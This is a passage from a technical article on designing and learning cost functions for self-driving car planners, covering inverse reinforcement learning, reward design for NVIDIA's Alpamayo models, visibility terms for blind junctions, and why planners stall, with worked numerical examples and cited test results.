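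Repeating the update on this one recording would keep lowering the jerk weight until it fell below zero and the cost function rewarded jerk. Training needs many recordings, including some in which drivers accepted a smaller gap for a gentler ride. The weights stop changing when the predicted averages match the human ones. Huang and colleagues also penalize large weights to keep the cost function from fitting chance patterns in the data.

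The denominator is hard to calculate because a car can take infinitely many trajectories, so Huang and colleagues approximate it with their sampled candidates. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that a method whose sampler uses knowledge of vehicle motion fitted test driving better than three other inverse reinforcement learning methods, and converged faster. With sampling, the learned weights depend on which candidates the software generates.

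In tests by Huang and colleagues, weights learned separately for each driver fitted that driver's later trajectories better than weights shared by all drivers. The fit was worse when the software's forecasts left out other vehicles' reactions.

The method can weigh only the features that engineers supply. In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig learned a cost for highway lane changes from five features: distance from the target lane, difference from the speed of traffic, turning rate, and time to collision with the vehicles ahead and behind. They then added a measure of how badly a standard forecasting model had just predicted each neighbouring car's motion. The average distance between the planned and human trajectories fell by 5.86 per cent on test data, and by 1 to 14 per cent on the individual datasets. The gain is modest, and results varied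 widely across the 163 test lane changes, but it suggests that the original five features left out something drivers respond to.

### Margins, cost maps and preferences

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn a cost without modelling probabilities. They look for weights under which the expert's trajectory costs less than every alternative τ, by a margin *L*(τ) that grows with how much the alternative differs from what the expert did:

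*J*(expert) ≤ *J*(τ) − *L*(τ)

Training finds the alternative that violates this condition most, then adjusts the weights to raise its cost and lower the cost of the expert's trajectory. In the lorry example, the maximum-entropy update used all three candidates, whereas a margin update would compare braking at once only with the alternative that most violates the condition. This avoids summing over all trajectories, because the method only needs a planner that can find the one with the lowest cost. However, it does not estimate how often people would choose each option.

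A weighted sum of features cannot express that a rut matters only at speed, unless an engineer adds that combination as a feature. The web page *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)* describes choosing features as one of roboticists' most frequent complaints about machine learning. LEARCH, short for "learning to search", reduces the problem by learning a nonlinear cost function. It runs the planner, compares the planned path with the expert's, and fits a correction that raises the cost of ground like that on the planner's path and lowers the cost of ground like that on the expert's. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to search*, report tests that included hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving across natural terrain. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, also used demonstrations to learn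 the cost function of Crusher, an off-road vehicle. Open country has little traffic, so these results are better evidence for choosing ground than for taking turns at a junction.

Neural networks can also learn the features and output a map of costs directly, as the cost-volume planner described earlier does. Huang and colleagues preferred a linear cost, arguing that a network may be harder to interpret and work less well in new conditions.

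Another route trains the weights on the planner's own output, by calculating how that output changes as each weight changes. Suppose a planner chooses a braking level *a*, in m/s², by minimising *w*ₚ*a*² + *w*ₛ(3 − *a*)², where *w*ₚ is the weight on passenger comfort and *w*ₛ the weight on keeping a safe gap. The minimum is at

*a* = 3*w*ₛ / (*w*ₚ + *w*ₛ)

With both weights at 1, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². If the human braked at 2 m/s², training should make the car brake harder. Differentiating the formula shows that *a* initially increases by 0.75 for each unit added to *w*ₛ, so training raises *w*ₛ until it is twice *w*ₚ, when the car's braking matches the human's. Software can do the same for a whole trajectory, working backwards through the optimiser from the error in the path to the weights. This requires a planner whose output changes smoothly with the weights, so it doesn't work for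 one that picks from a fixed list, like the planner in the double-parked van example.

All these methods depend on somebody having driven the scene well. Aurora, whose ranker learns mainly by maximum-entropy methods and LEARCH, also has people label virtual tests when expert driving is unavailable or not informative enough. Bagnell connects this with learning from pairwise preferences, in which a person says only that trajectory A is better than trajectory B. A common model of such answers is

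*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*J*(A) − *J*(B)))

which is the maximum-entropy formula with two candidates. If A costs one unit less than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Training changes the cost function until its predictions fit the answers. Developers of language models use the same technique under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

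Human preferences let engineers collect judgments about dangerous situations, such as a truck stopped across a railway line, without staging them. Preferences are less useful for measuring comfort, because a person watching a replay cannot feel the vehicle braking.

### Further training with a reward

Some current driving models learn first from recordings and then from a reward. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a neural network that takes in camera images and produces a short written explanation and a trajectory for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA first trains it to copy human trajectories and reference explanations. During reinforcement learning, the model then generates several explanation-and-trajectory pairs for the same scene, a reward scores each pair, and training makes the pairs with above-average scores more likely. A penalty for moving away from the copied behaviour limits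 the damage a faulty reward can do.

The reward has three parts. A separate reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. A rule-based check gives 1 if the trajectory does what the explanation describes, and 0 if it doesn't. The third part scores the trajectory *x* itself:

*r* = λ₁‖*x* − *x*(expert)‖² + λ₂ · [collision] + λ₃ · jerk(*x*)

The bracket equals 1 if the trajectory hits something and 0 otherwise. The formula gives no values for the weights λ, but they must be negative because every term grows as the driving gets worse. The first term depends on the recording of the human's driving, so an equally safe trajectory that differs from the human's still gets a lower reward. None of the three terms measures progress directly, and none measures the view of hidden road or whether the car has stopped somewhere dangerous.

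NVIDIA added the parts one at a time to a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average distance from human path (m) | Explanation grade | Match between explanation and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanation | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reward for explanation and match | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
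| Reward for explanation, match and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation improved the explanations, but the trajectories matched them less often. Close encounters fell most with the safety reward, which penalised unsafe trajectories directly. These results come from recorded scenes, where other road users do not react to the car. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports that the share of runs that left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent in 75 simulated scenes. That test compared models trained with and without written explanations, so it does not measure the effect of the reward.

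In one of its examples, the model trained only by copying stopped partway at a stop sign and never moved off again, although its explanation was that the car would accelerate after stopping. After training with the reward for matching its explanation, the model stopped, waited for the junction to clear and drove on. Training included no penalty for stalling, so it would not have fixed the stall if the explanation had also been to stay put.

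Developers can use NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* to train a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, in closed-loop simulation. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s own simulated tests, other road users followed their recorded paths. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes adding traffic that responds to the car, which matters for any behaviour that depends on others giving way.

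NVIDIA has published weights for an example reward in AlpaGym:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1 |
| Any collision | −10 |
| Leaving the road | −5 |
| Distance from the recorded trajectory | −0.01 |

If a collision had no further consequences, a policy that maximised the total reward would accept a surprisingly high collision risk, almost 10 per cent, for one more unit of progress. NVIDIA presents the reward as a deliberately simple start and advises developers to add terms for the failures they see in simulation. The example has no comfort term. A car that stops across a junction loses progress, but its reward is no lower than that of a car that stops somewhere safe, if both have made the same progress and are the same distance from the recorded trajectory.

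NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model. The model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 simulated scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The ranges overlap and the models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the reward contributed.

In the master's thesis *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, Cole (2026) argues that rewards centred on one vehicle can leave cars stalled at junctions without signals. When several cars arrive together, each can avoid a collision by waiting, so none of them goes. Cole adds a term to Alpamayo-R1's training that penalises a car for moving in ways its neighbours would not have predicted, so that a car about to go shows it early. The diagnosis is plausible, but the thesis lists the trained model's benchmark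 results as pending.

### What recordings cannot teach

Several cost functions can fit the same driving. In the lorry example, braking at once has the lowest cost whenever both weights are positive and the gap weight exceeds the jerk weight. With a jerk weight of 1, gap weights of 1.5 and 10 both reproduce the human's choice. They lead to different choices in a scene where only violent braking, with a jerk of 6, preserves the full gap, and easing off, with a jerk of 1, leaves it two units short. Braking has a cost of 6 at either gap weight. Easing off has a cost of 4 at a gap weight of 1.5, so the car eases off, but 21 at a gap weight of 10, so the car brakes.

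The maximum-entropy model narrows the choice of cost function by fitting how often drivers take each action as well as which action is most common. The result still depends on the list of features and on an assumption about how people depart from their best option. Samavi and colleagues compared two cost functions, one of which had an extra feature. The two produced nearly the same lane change when neighbouring cars behaved predictably, but when the researchers made a neighbouring car zigzag, the function with the extra feature delayed the lane change and kept the car farther away. Engineers who compared the two only in orderly traffic would have little reason to prefer either.

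Dangerous stalls are harder to learn from human driving because good drivers seldom stop on a railway crossing. Suppose an engineer includes a feature for stopping there, and the current cost function already gives such a stop a probability of one in 100,000 because it wastes time. If the human drivers never stop there, the difference that drives the weight update is 0.00001, and the weight hardly moves from its starting value. In ordinary traffic, the delay term makes up for the missing penalty. But when the road beyond the crossing is blocked and every candidate is equally slow, stopping on the rails has no higher cost than stopping before them.

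Filtering training data can remove the few examples of drivers recovering from a dangerous stop. Annotators for *Alpamayo-R1* discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. This makes sense for a model that imitates its training data, but it could also discard a clip of a driver who stopped on a crossing, realised the mistake and drove clear.

Drivers often creep forward to see round a parked van, so the recordings contain examples, but a track of positions and speeds shows only a car moving slowly near a junction. If the features include speed and jerk but not visibility, the learned cost function can only represent this as a preference for low speed. The resulting planner may then crawl through junctions with a clear view, or wait behind the van where its sensors will never see the road. *Alpamayo-R1*'s automatic labels divide motion into actions such as "gentle accelerate", "maintain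 speed" and "stop", which don't distinguish creeping for a view from creeping in a queue. A written explanation could distinguish them if the person or model writing it recognises why the driver moved.

### Guardrails and their limits

For rare scenes, Bagnell recommends writing some requirements by hand, as Aurora does with its invariants. He calls it "slow, expensive, and error-prone" to learn what engineers can design in. For example, engineers can specify that a truck should stay on the road without collecting thousands of recordings of trucks leaving it. Applying that rule requires software with a meaningful internal representation of the roadway, which is an argument against networks that go from images to steering with no interpretable step in between. Bagnell limits his case for hand-written rules to such requirements. He argues that most driving is subtle and that a truck following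 inflexible rules would be hard for other drivers to predict, so Aurora relies mainly on data.

Fifteen years earlier, he had co-written the LEARCH paper, which argued for learning. Ratliff and colleagues wrote there that people can often describe or demonstrate a behaviour easily, but that designing a controller to produce it is difficult and expensive. The two positions are compatible if engineers write down what is easy to state and have the system learn the rest.

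But hand-written terms also fail in rare situations. A rule for wrong-way traffic covers only that case, and somebody has to think of it first. Adding terms for failures seen in simulation, as NVIDIA recommends, covers only failures that the simulator has produced. Even a sound rule can have exceptions, such as when a police officer waves vehicles onto the verge. *Alpamayo-R1* offers some evidence for training a model to reason about unfamiliar scenes instead. Training with written explanations reduced the error in predicted trajectories by about 5 per cent on ordinary test scenes and 12 per cent on difficult ones. But the difficult scenes also came from recordings of people driving, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle situations that no driver in the data had faced.

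Guardrails work best when engineers can state the condition, the car can detect it, and exceptions almost never arise. A rule to stay on the roadway nearly meets these criteria, but a ban on stopping inside a junction does not, because the car must stop there if a pedestrian steps in front of it. Engineers can still penalise stopping in a junction in the cost function, but they will have to choose most of the weight themselves.

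## Rewarding a better view of hidden traffic

Drivers creep forward to see around a parked van, but recordings rarely show that purpose, so engineers can write it into the cost function themselves as a visibility term.

At a blind junction, a car gains most of its extra view at the end of its move forward. Suppose the front corner of a parked van is 3 metres to the left of the car's sensor, and the centre of the crossing lane is 4 metres beyond that corner. When the sensor is *d* metres short of the corner, its view extends 3 × (1 + 4/*d*) metres to the left along the crossing lane.

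| Sensor's distance short of the corner (m) | Visible crossing lane (m) | Warning of a car at 50 km/h (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 51 | 3.7 |

Creeping forward 3 metres adds 9 metres of view, and creeping another 0.75 metres adds 36 metres more. A planner that considers stopping points a metre apart could miss most of this benefit.

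### What a visibility term can measure

A car that edges out from behind an obstacle sees past it at a wider angle. Andersen, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Optimization and Situational Analysis Framework for Autonomous Overtaking with Visibility Maximization*, reward that angle directly:

*J*(view) = −λφ

Here φ is the angle between the sensor's straight-ahead line and the edge of the obstacle, and λ is the weight. The angle is negative while the obstacle hides everything beyond it on the car's own side of the road, and becomes positive once the hidden part shrinks to a limited blind spot. A planner can compute φ quickly, but the same angle can reveal 60 metres of oncoming lane or only a hedge.

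Visible area takes more computation. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024), in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, divide the surroundings into small cells and estimate the chance of seeing each hidden cell *u* from a possible position *s*. The line of sight has to pass through every cell in between, so

*P*(see *u* from *s*) = ∏ₖ (1 − *o*ₖ)

where *o*ₖ is the probability that something occupies cell *k* on the line. If three cells lie in between, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of a clear view is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40 per cent. The score for a position is the average over the *n* hidden cells that matter:

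*v*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σᵤ *P*(see *u* from *s*)

Neither measure estimates how much harm a hidden vehicle could do. Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller, in *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions*, do this by scattering imaginary vehicles along the lanes that matter. They drop the ones in plain view, because the sensors would have detected a real vehicle there. The visibility risk is

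*R* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *P*ᵢ*S*ᵢ, with *S*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ/*v*ₘₐₓ)²

where *N* counts all the imaginary vehicles, including the dropped ones. *P*ᵢ is 1 if hidden vehicle *i* would collide with the car at their present speeds and 0 if it would not, and *v*ᵢ is their relative speed. If a tenth of the vehicles would hit the car at half the maximum relative speed, *R* is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* also uses known road layouts to forecast the risk from unseen vehicles.

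Visibility risk is closest to what engineers care about, but it depends on more assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that their imaginary vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere on the lane and to travel at any speed up to 10 per cent above the limit. A lane that carries three cars an hour therefore counts as much as a busy one.

### Overtaking a parked car

Andersen and colleagues' test cars in Singapore often encountered an illegally parked vehicle blocking their lane on a two-way street. With an earlier planner, the car would pull out to pass, detect more parked cars beyond the first, and stop where oncoming traffic might appear in order to replan.

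The newer planner switches between five modes: following the lane, looking, overtaking, merging back and waiting. In the looking mode, it gives weight to the viewing angle and lowers the penalty for leaving the lane centre, so the car edges out. It switches to overtaking when it can see 4 metres (about a car's length) of its own lane beyond the obstacle and has enough time to pass. It calculates that time by assuming that an unseen car is approaching at the speed limit from the edge of sensor range.

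This assumption is demanding for a car with short-range sensors. The simulated lidar had a range of 50 metres. If the speed limit were 50 km/h, an oncoming car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds. In that time the test car, which had a top speed of 5 m/s, would travel at most 18 metres.

The researchers tuned the weight λ in simulation. With a higher weight than the one they chose, the car swung out earlier and more abruptly, and often had to wait or merge back when an oncoming car came into range. With a lower weight, it moved out so late that it could no longer abort the overtaking. A visibility term can therefore be unsafe if it is either too weak or too strong.

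On public roads, a converted electric car passed an illegally parked vehicle with 73 centimetres to spare. In another run, it met oncoming traffic, waited and then completed the manoeuvre. In a third, a jaywalker appeared after the car had committed to passing several parked vehicles. The car braked hard and stopped, and at one point came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle in its own lane. Andersen and colleagues chose these runs because they were interesting, and they report no overall success rate. They also say that the planner can get stuck, partly because it cannot reverse, and that it still needs a safety driver.

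### Looking only where traffic has priority

Wang and colleagues object that maximising the viewing angle fails on many road layouts, because only some of the road matters for a given manoeuvre. Their planner marks a region of interest covering the lanes where other traffic has right of way. At a junction where traffic from the right has priority, a car going straight on needs to watch only the road on its right. A car turning left must also watch the oncoming lane.

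The planner first checks each trajectory for safety. It calculates the areas that visible vehicles could reach, and those that hidden vehicles could reach if they emerged at top speed, and discards any trajectory that enters them. It then ranks the remaining trajectories by visibility risk, comfort, speed and distance from the lane centre.

For each candidate, the planner predicts how the view will change over the next second, in steps of a tenth of a second:

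*R*(candidate) = Σₓ γˣ*R*ₓ

*R*ₓ is the visibility risk after *x* steps, and γ is 0.8, so the risk at the tenth step counts for about 11 per cent of its value. The sum rewards moving towards a better view before the car reaches it.

Wang and colleagues simulated a self-driving car following a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s on a curved two-way street. Without the visibility term, the car stayed in the lane centre and never overtook, because the safety check treated the unseen part of the opposite lane as occupied. With the term, the car moved to the left edge of its own lane, detected that the road was clear and overtook. It abandoned the attempt when an oncoming car was too close or when it detected a second slow vehicle in front of the first.

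The researchers also simulated a real junction in Karlsruhe where a parked car hid the road to the right. With the visibility term, the self-driving car moved left, braked earlier and more gently, and kept a higher average speed than it did under a planner with the same kind of safety check but no visibility term. These tests show clearly how the term works, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work on the road, because the researchers tuned the weights by hand and assumed that the car detected every visible obstacle perfectly.

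### Obstacles on both sides

On a street with parked cars on both sides, moving left improves the view past the cars on the right and worsens it past the cars on the left. If the planner adds a separate visibility cost for each obstacle, the costs can cancel out and leave the car in the middle of its lane. Gilhuly and colleagues avoid this by scoring each position on the total relevant hidden ground it reveals. A small move left that reveals 30 hidden cells on one side and loses 10 on the other has a net gain of 20.

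They store these scores in an 80-by-80-metre map with cells 40 centimetres wide, so the planner can look up the value of any position instead of recalculating the view for every trajectory. Updating the map took 56 milliseconds on average with a powerful graphics card, which fits within a 100-millisecond planning cycle.

Gilhuly and colleagues compared the map with two other visibility terms in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One was their own version of Andersen and colleagues' angle reward, applied only to the nearest obstacle. The other came from Higgins and Bezzo's planner for small robots, which treats each obstacle as a circle and adds up the costs. They set the weights so that all three responded similarly to a single parked car. A separate safety controller slowed the car whenever a pedestrian might run out from a hidden area. At a target speed of 10 m/s, the averages were:

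| Visibility term | Shift towards road centre, few obstacles (m) | Speed, few obstacles (m/s) | Shift towards road centre, many obstacles (m) | Speed, many obstacles (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of visible area | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Angle past nearest obstacle | 0.7 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Sum over circular obstacles | 0.8 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

The map had no advantage over the angle reward when there were few obstacles, but with many obstacles the car drove about 13 per cent faster with the map, because it had a better view and the safety controller slowed it less. At a target speed of 5 m/s, the difference almost disappeared. Gilhuly and colleagues do not report collisions, so the result is about efficiency rather than safety.

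The scores are also relative, because the method rescales them to run from 0 to 1 along the planned route. If the best position reveals 52 per cent of the hidden ground and the worst reveals 50 per cent, rescaling can make this small difference count as much as the difference between seeing everything and seeing nothing. The car may then leave its lane centre to gain very little information.

### Nudging forward without a bonus

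A car can also move to get a better view when its cost function doesn't reward the view at all. McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, built such a system at the Toyota Research Institute and MIT for junctions without traffic lights. It divides each crossing lane into short segments and adds up the expected number of incidents if the car were to go now:

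*r* = Σᵢ *P*(incident | segment *i* occupied) × *P*(segment *i* occupied | observations)

"Incident" includes collisions, near misses and cutting off another driver. The first probability is 0 if a vehicle in the segment is too far away to arrive before the car has cleared the junction. It is 1 if the vehicle is within its comfortable stopping distance. Between those distances, the probability falls as distance increases, because a more distant driver has more time to notice the car.

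The second probability depends on what the sensors have seen. McGill and colleagues assume that the sensors report a vehicle 85 per cent of the time when one is present and 5 per cent of the time when none is. Suppose the system gives a segment a 20 per cent chance of being occupied, and the sensors then report it empty. The new probability is

(0.15 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 3.8 per cent.

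A second empty reading lowers the probability of occupancy to 0.6 per cent, if no traffic has entered the segment in the meantime. A hidden segment gets no readings, so its probability stays at a level set by the expected flow of traffic. Engineers can also set the system to treat every segment as occupied until the sensors detect that it is empty.

The car goes when *r* falls below a threshold. Until then, within a set distance *d*₀ of the junction, it follows a simple speed rule:

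speed = (*d*/*d*₀) × normal speed

where *d* is the remaining distance. If *d*₀ is 10 metres and the normal speed is 5 m/s, the car does 2 m/s when it is 4 metres away and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. It spends more time where the view is better, and each new reading changes the risk. Because the speed reaches zero at the edge of the junction, engineers have to place that edge far enough forward for the sensors to see past the obstacle. Otherwise the car may never go.

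MIT News' *Better autonomous “reasoning” at tricky intersections* describes more than 100 trials in which remote-controlled cars turned left at a busy, obstructed junction in a model city. The cars avoided collisions 70 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions, while some other models collided in every run. A 70 per cent success rate would be unacceptable on a road, but the trials used one-tenth-scale cars in constant cross traffic, which made the task unusually hard. The model did not yet include pedestrians.

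The trials also showed that lingering in the middle of a junction increases the risk. The formula gives the same result because a slower crossing gives more distant vehicles time to arrive, and if the car crosses extremely slowly, any vehicle in view is a reason not to start.

### What a look is worth

A visibility bonus rewards the view whether or not it is useful. Decision theory values information by how much it is expected to improve the decision that follows:

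value of looking = (lowest expected cost without looking) − (expected cost of the best choice after looking)

In the earlier example of the van at the stop line, crossing a clear road cost 3, waiting cost 10 and rolling forward to look cost 1. Suppose crossing into traffic adds a collision cost of 1,000, and looking shows for certain whether the road is clear.

| Chance that the road is clear | Best cost without looking | Expected cost after looking | Value of looking |
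|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 (wait) | 9.65 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 10.0 (wait) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 99.99% | 3.1 (cross) | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Rolling forward to look is worth its cost of 1 only in the middle row. In the other two rows, the view is unlikely to change the car's decision because the best action is already almost certain. A fixed bonus of 5 for seeing the same stretch of road would make the car roll forward in all three rows.

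The general form of this calculation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for each possible arrangement of hidden traffic. It then finds the action *a* with the lowest expected cost, taking into account what it might observe and do next:

*V*(*b*) = minₐ [*c*(*b*, *a*) + γ Σₒ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)]

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *o* is a possible observation and *b*′ is the belief after that observation. The formula contains no visibility term. Creeping forward has a low total cost when it yields observations that lead to better choices later.

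The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 10 possible manoeuvres and 5 possible observations at each step, the tree of possible plans has 50 branches after one step and more than 15 billion after six. Wang and colleagues call solving such a problem "computationally intractable". That is fair for exact solutions, but approximate methods need less computation because they search only part of the tree.

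A planner called SOAP gives some idea of how long it takes to plan ahead for what the car might discover. It models the encounter with hidden traffic as a game against an opponent rather than as a POMDP. Jia, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, ran its published code and measured average planning times per trajectory of 328 seconds for overtaking, 8.8 seconds at a T-junction and 18.9 seconds at a crossroads. A planner that replans ten times a second would need to be at least 80 times faster, even at the T-junction.

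*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) notes that accounting for hidden risks over a long period can take too much computation for real-time control, and that avoiding every possible hidden road user may be impossible or make the car far too cautious. It proposes a probabilistic safety certificate, which controls the risk from hidden traffic without requiring the car to avoid every worst case.

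### Learning to look

Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation to the training stage. Jia and colleagues' system, Pad-AI, learns in simulated traffic where vehicles emerge from hidden areas at different times and speeds. Its reward is negative when the car collides, zero when a safety check interrupts a manoeuvre, and positive when the car completes one. The reward has no term for visibility, but the car learns to edge out and look because that helps it complete its manoeuvres.

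Pad-AI's design makes this easier to learn. It receives the outline of the visible area as an input, and its success rate in overtaking fell by 42 per cent without this input. It also chooses between short manoeuvres, such as edging out or giving way, and follows each for about a second. It learned poorly when it chose a new action every tenth of a second.

Jia and colleagues tested four planners in CARLA, with 100 runs for each situation. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of successful runs, the percentage with a collision, and the average speed in successful runs.

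| Planner | Overtaking a truck | T-junction | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers visible vehicles only | 63%, 37%, 12.3 m/s | 54%, 46%, 12.1 m/s | 23%, 77%, 11.7 m/s |
| Avoids everywhere a hidden vehicle could reach | 100%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 23%, 0%, 5.9 m/s | 12%, 0%, 5.1 m/s |
| SOAP | 100%, 0%, 9.4 m/s | 100%, 0%, 8.8 m/s | 67%, 33%, 10.5 m/s |
| Pad-AI | 100%, 0%, 9.5 m/s | 100%, 0%, 9.3 m/s | 100%, 0%, 7.1 m/s |

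The cautious planner never collided, but it failed to get through the crossroads in 88 of 100 runs, sometimes because it froze. Pad-AI got through every time and took less than a tenth of a second to plan. At the crossroads it drove more slowly than SOAP, which collided in a third of its runs.

These results are promising, but a system with no collisions in 100 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The researchers also designed the hidden vehicles' behaviour themselves and had not yet tested Pad-AI on a road. If real drivers emerge in ways that its training left out, the system may look in the wrong place or too late.

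### Planning to be seen

An obstacle that hides crossing traffic from the car often hides the car from crossing traffic too. Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, in *Generating Visibility-Aware Trajectories for Cooperative and Proactive Motion Planning*, add a cost for how uncertain another driver is likely to be about the car's position:

*J* = *J*(comfort and progress) + *k* Σₜ *variance*ₜ

The variance measures the spread of places where the other driver might think the car is. It grows while the car is in that driver's blind spot and shrinks when the car comes back into view. In a version for lane changes, the planner counts only the variance at the end of the manoeuvre, when the two vehicles are most likely to interact.

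Suppose the car brakes inside another vehicle's blind spot, and the other driver knows only that the car's speed is between zero and *u*, its speed when it disappeared. After *T* seconds, the variance of the driver's estimate of the car's position is *T*²*u*²/12. If the car entered at 8 m/s and has been hidden for 2 seconds, the typical error (standard deviation) is 4.6 metres, compared with 2.3 metres if it entered at 4 m/s. The visibility cost therefore favours slowing down before the car disappears.

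In 25 simulated lane changes, the term reduced the uncertainty cost by just over 10 per cent but made the trajectory less comfortable or less direct. At a simulated blind junction, the car moved sideways to come into view sooner when the weight *k* was high, and sped up to spend less time hidden when it was low. Speeding up reduces the measured uncertainty but gives both drivers less time to react if they meet. The method also needs an accurate forecast of the other vehicle's movement. Buckman and colleagues did not test whether real drivers noticed the car sooner.

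### When a better view makes driving worse

A visibility term can reward the car for seeing places that don't matter. Gilhuly and colleagues count a hidden cell only if someone there could reach the car's path in time. For a pedestrian running at 1.9 m/s and a plan that covers 2.5 seconds, this excludes anything more than 4.75 metres from the path. This is a straight-line distance, so ground behind a fence can still count unless the map shows that nobody could come from there. Wang and colleagues' region of interest is more selective, but it leaves out roads where traffic is supposed to give way, so the car gets no reward for a better view of a road where a driver might ignore a give-way sign.

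The best view past a parked car is often from the middle of the road. In Gilhuly and colleagues' tests with many obstacles, the car moved an average of 0.9 metres towards the centre. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side, so that shift would put it 15 centimetres over the line. The simulated streets had no moving traffic, so the tests could not show whether the car would move back for an oncoming lorry. Wang and colleagues' planner offers better protection because it first discards trajectories that oncoming traffic could reach, and only then considers the view. Even so, a car that keeps moving out and back for a slightly better angle may confuse other drivers, and a bonus added at every step can encourage the car to linger at a good viewpoint.

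Moving forward to see more can also put the front of the car into traffic. Andersen and colleagues mounted their lidar at the front of the car, while Wang and colleagues simulated a sensor in the middle of the roof. In the example of the parked van, the sensor has to be 25 centimetres short of the van's corner to see 51 metres of the crossing lane. At that point, a car with the sensor on its bumper is still entirely behind the corner, but a car with the sensor on its roof, 2 metres farther back, already has its bumper 1.75 metres past the corner. A crossing car 2 metres wide would then pass 1.25 metres in front of that bumper.

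A visibility term that considers only the sensor's position gives the same reward to two cars whose sensors are in the same place, even if one car's nose extends further into the road. The planner has to include the whole body of the car in its collision cost, and that cost has to account for what happens if the better view reveals oncoming traffic. A car that rolls forward, sees a lorry coming and stops may have its nose in the lorry's path and no room to reverse because another vehicle is close behind.

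## Penalising stops in dangerous places

A car stopped with its nose in a crossing lane is in more danger than one stopped behind the stop line, but most of the cost terms covered so far treat the two positions alike. In both, the car has no jerk or acceleration and isn't driving into anything. Unless a term accounts for where the car has stopped, the planner may have little reason to move it.

### Why planners stall

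If an objective doesn't reward progress, standing still is often the best choice. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, give the example of an earlier training reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, a policy that never moved would be optimal under that reward. The earlier system learned to drive only because its developers also trained it to copy human drivers, and because the other vehicles in its simulator replayed recorded movements, so they would run into a stationary car.

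A delay term discourages waiting, but it can fail when the planning horizon is short, as in the earlier example of the car at the stop line. Suppose delay costs 1 per second, the planner looks 3 seconds ahead, and pulling out costs 4 in jerk and risk. Holding still costs only 3 in each planning cycle, so the car keeps waiting, and after a minute it has built up a delay cost of 60 to avoid a cost of 4. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this kind of failure paralysis, in which, each time the robot replans, doing nothing for one more cycle costs slightly less than committing to a move. One remedy is to increase the delay weight as the car waits. If the weight rises by 0.1 for each second already spent waiting, holding still costs more than 4 after about 3.4 seconds, so the car pulls out.

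A penalty for stopping, however large, does not help if the planner has ruled out every way forward. *Joint Multi-Policy Behavior Estimation and Receding-Horizon Trajectory Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Zhou, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) describes a car trying to merge into a dense lane of slow traffic. A human driver can usually pull in because someone makes room. A planner that leaves this cooperation out of its predictions may find all forward paths unsafe and freeze.

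Many planners also stop by default when they cannot find a new plan. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), a robot that finds no new plan within a planning cycle brakes to a stop and stays there until it finds one. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) has a passenger car brake in the same circumstances. Stopping is a sensible way to avoid driving into something, but it is much safer in a car park than on a railway crossing.

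Some stalls come from faults outside the cost function. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests planning software for faults, describes one in Baidu's Apollo driving system. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and at a stop sign only the software's stop-sign mode lets the car ignore that wall and drive on. In the test, the car tried to change lanes before turning right at a stop sign. The lane change failed, so Apollo calculated a new route, cleared its planning history and left the stop-sign mode. The wall remained and the car never moved again, a fault that a higher stall penalty would not have fixed.

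### Proper stops and dangerous stalls

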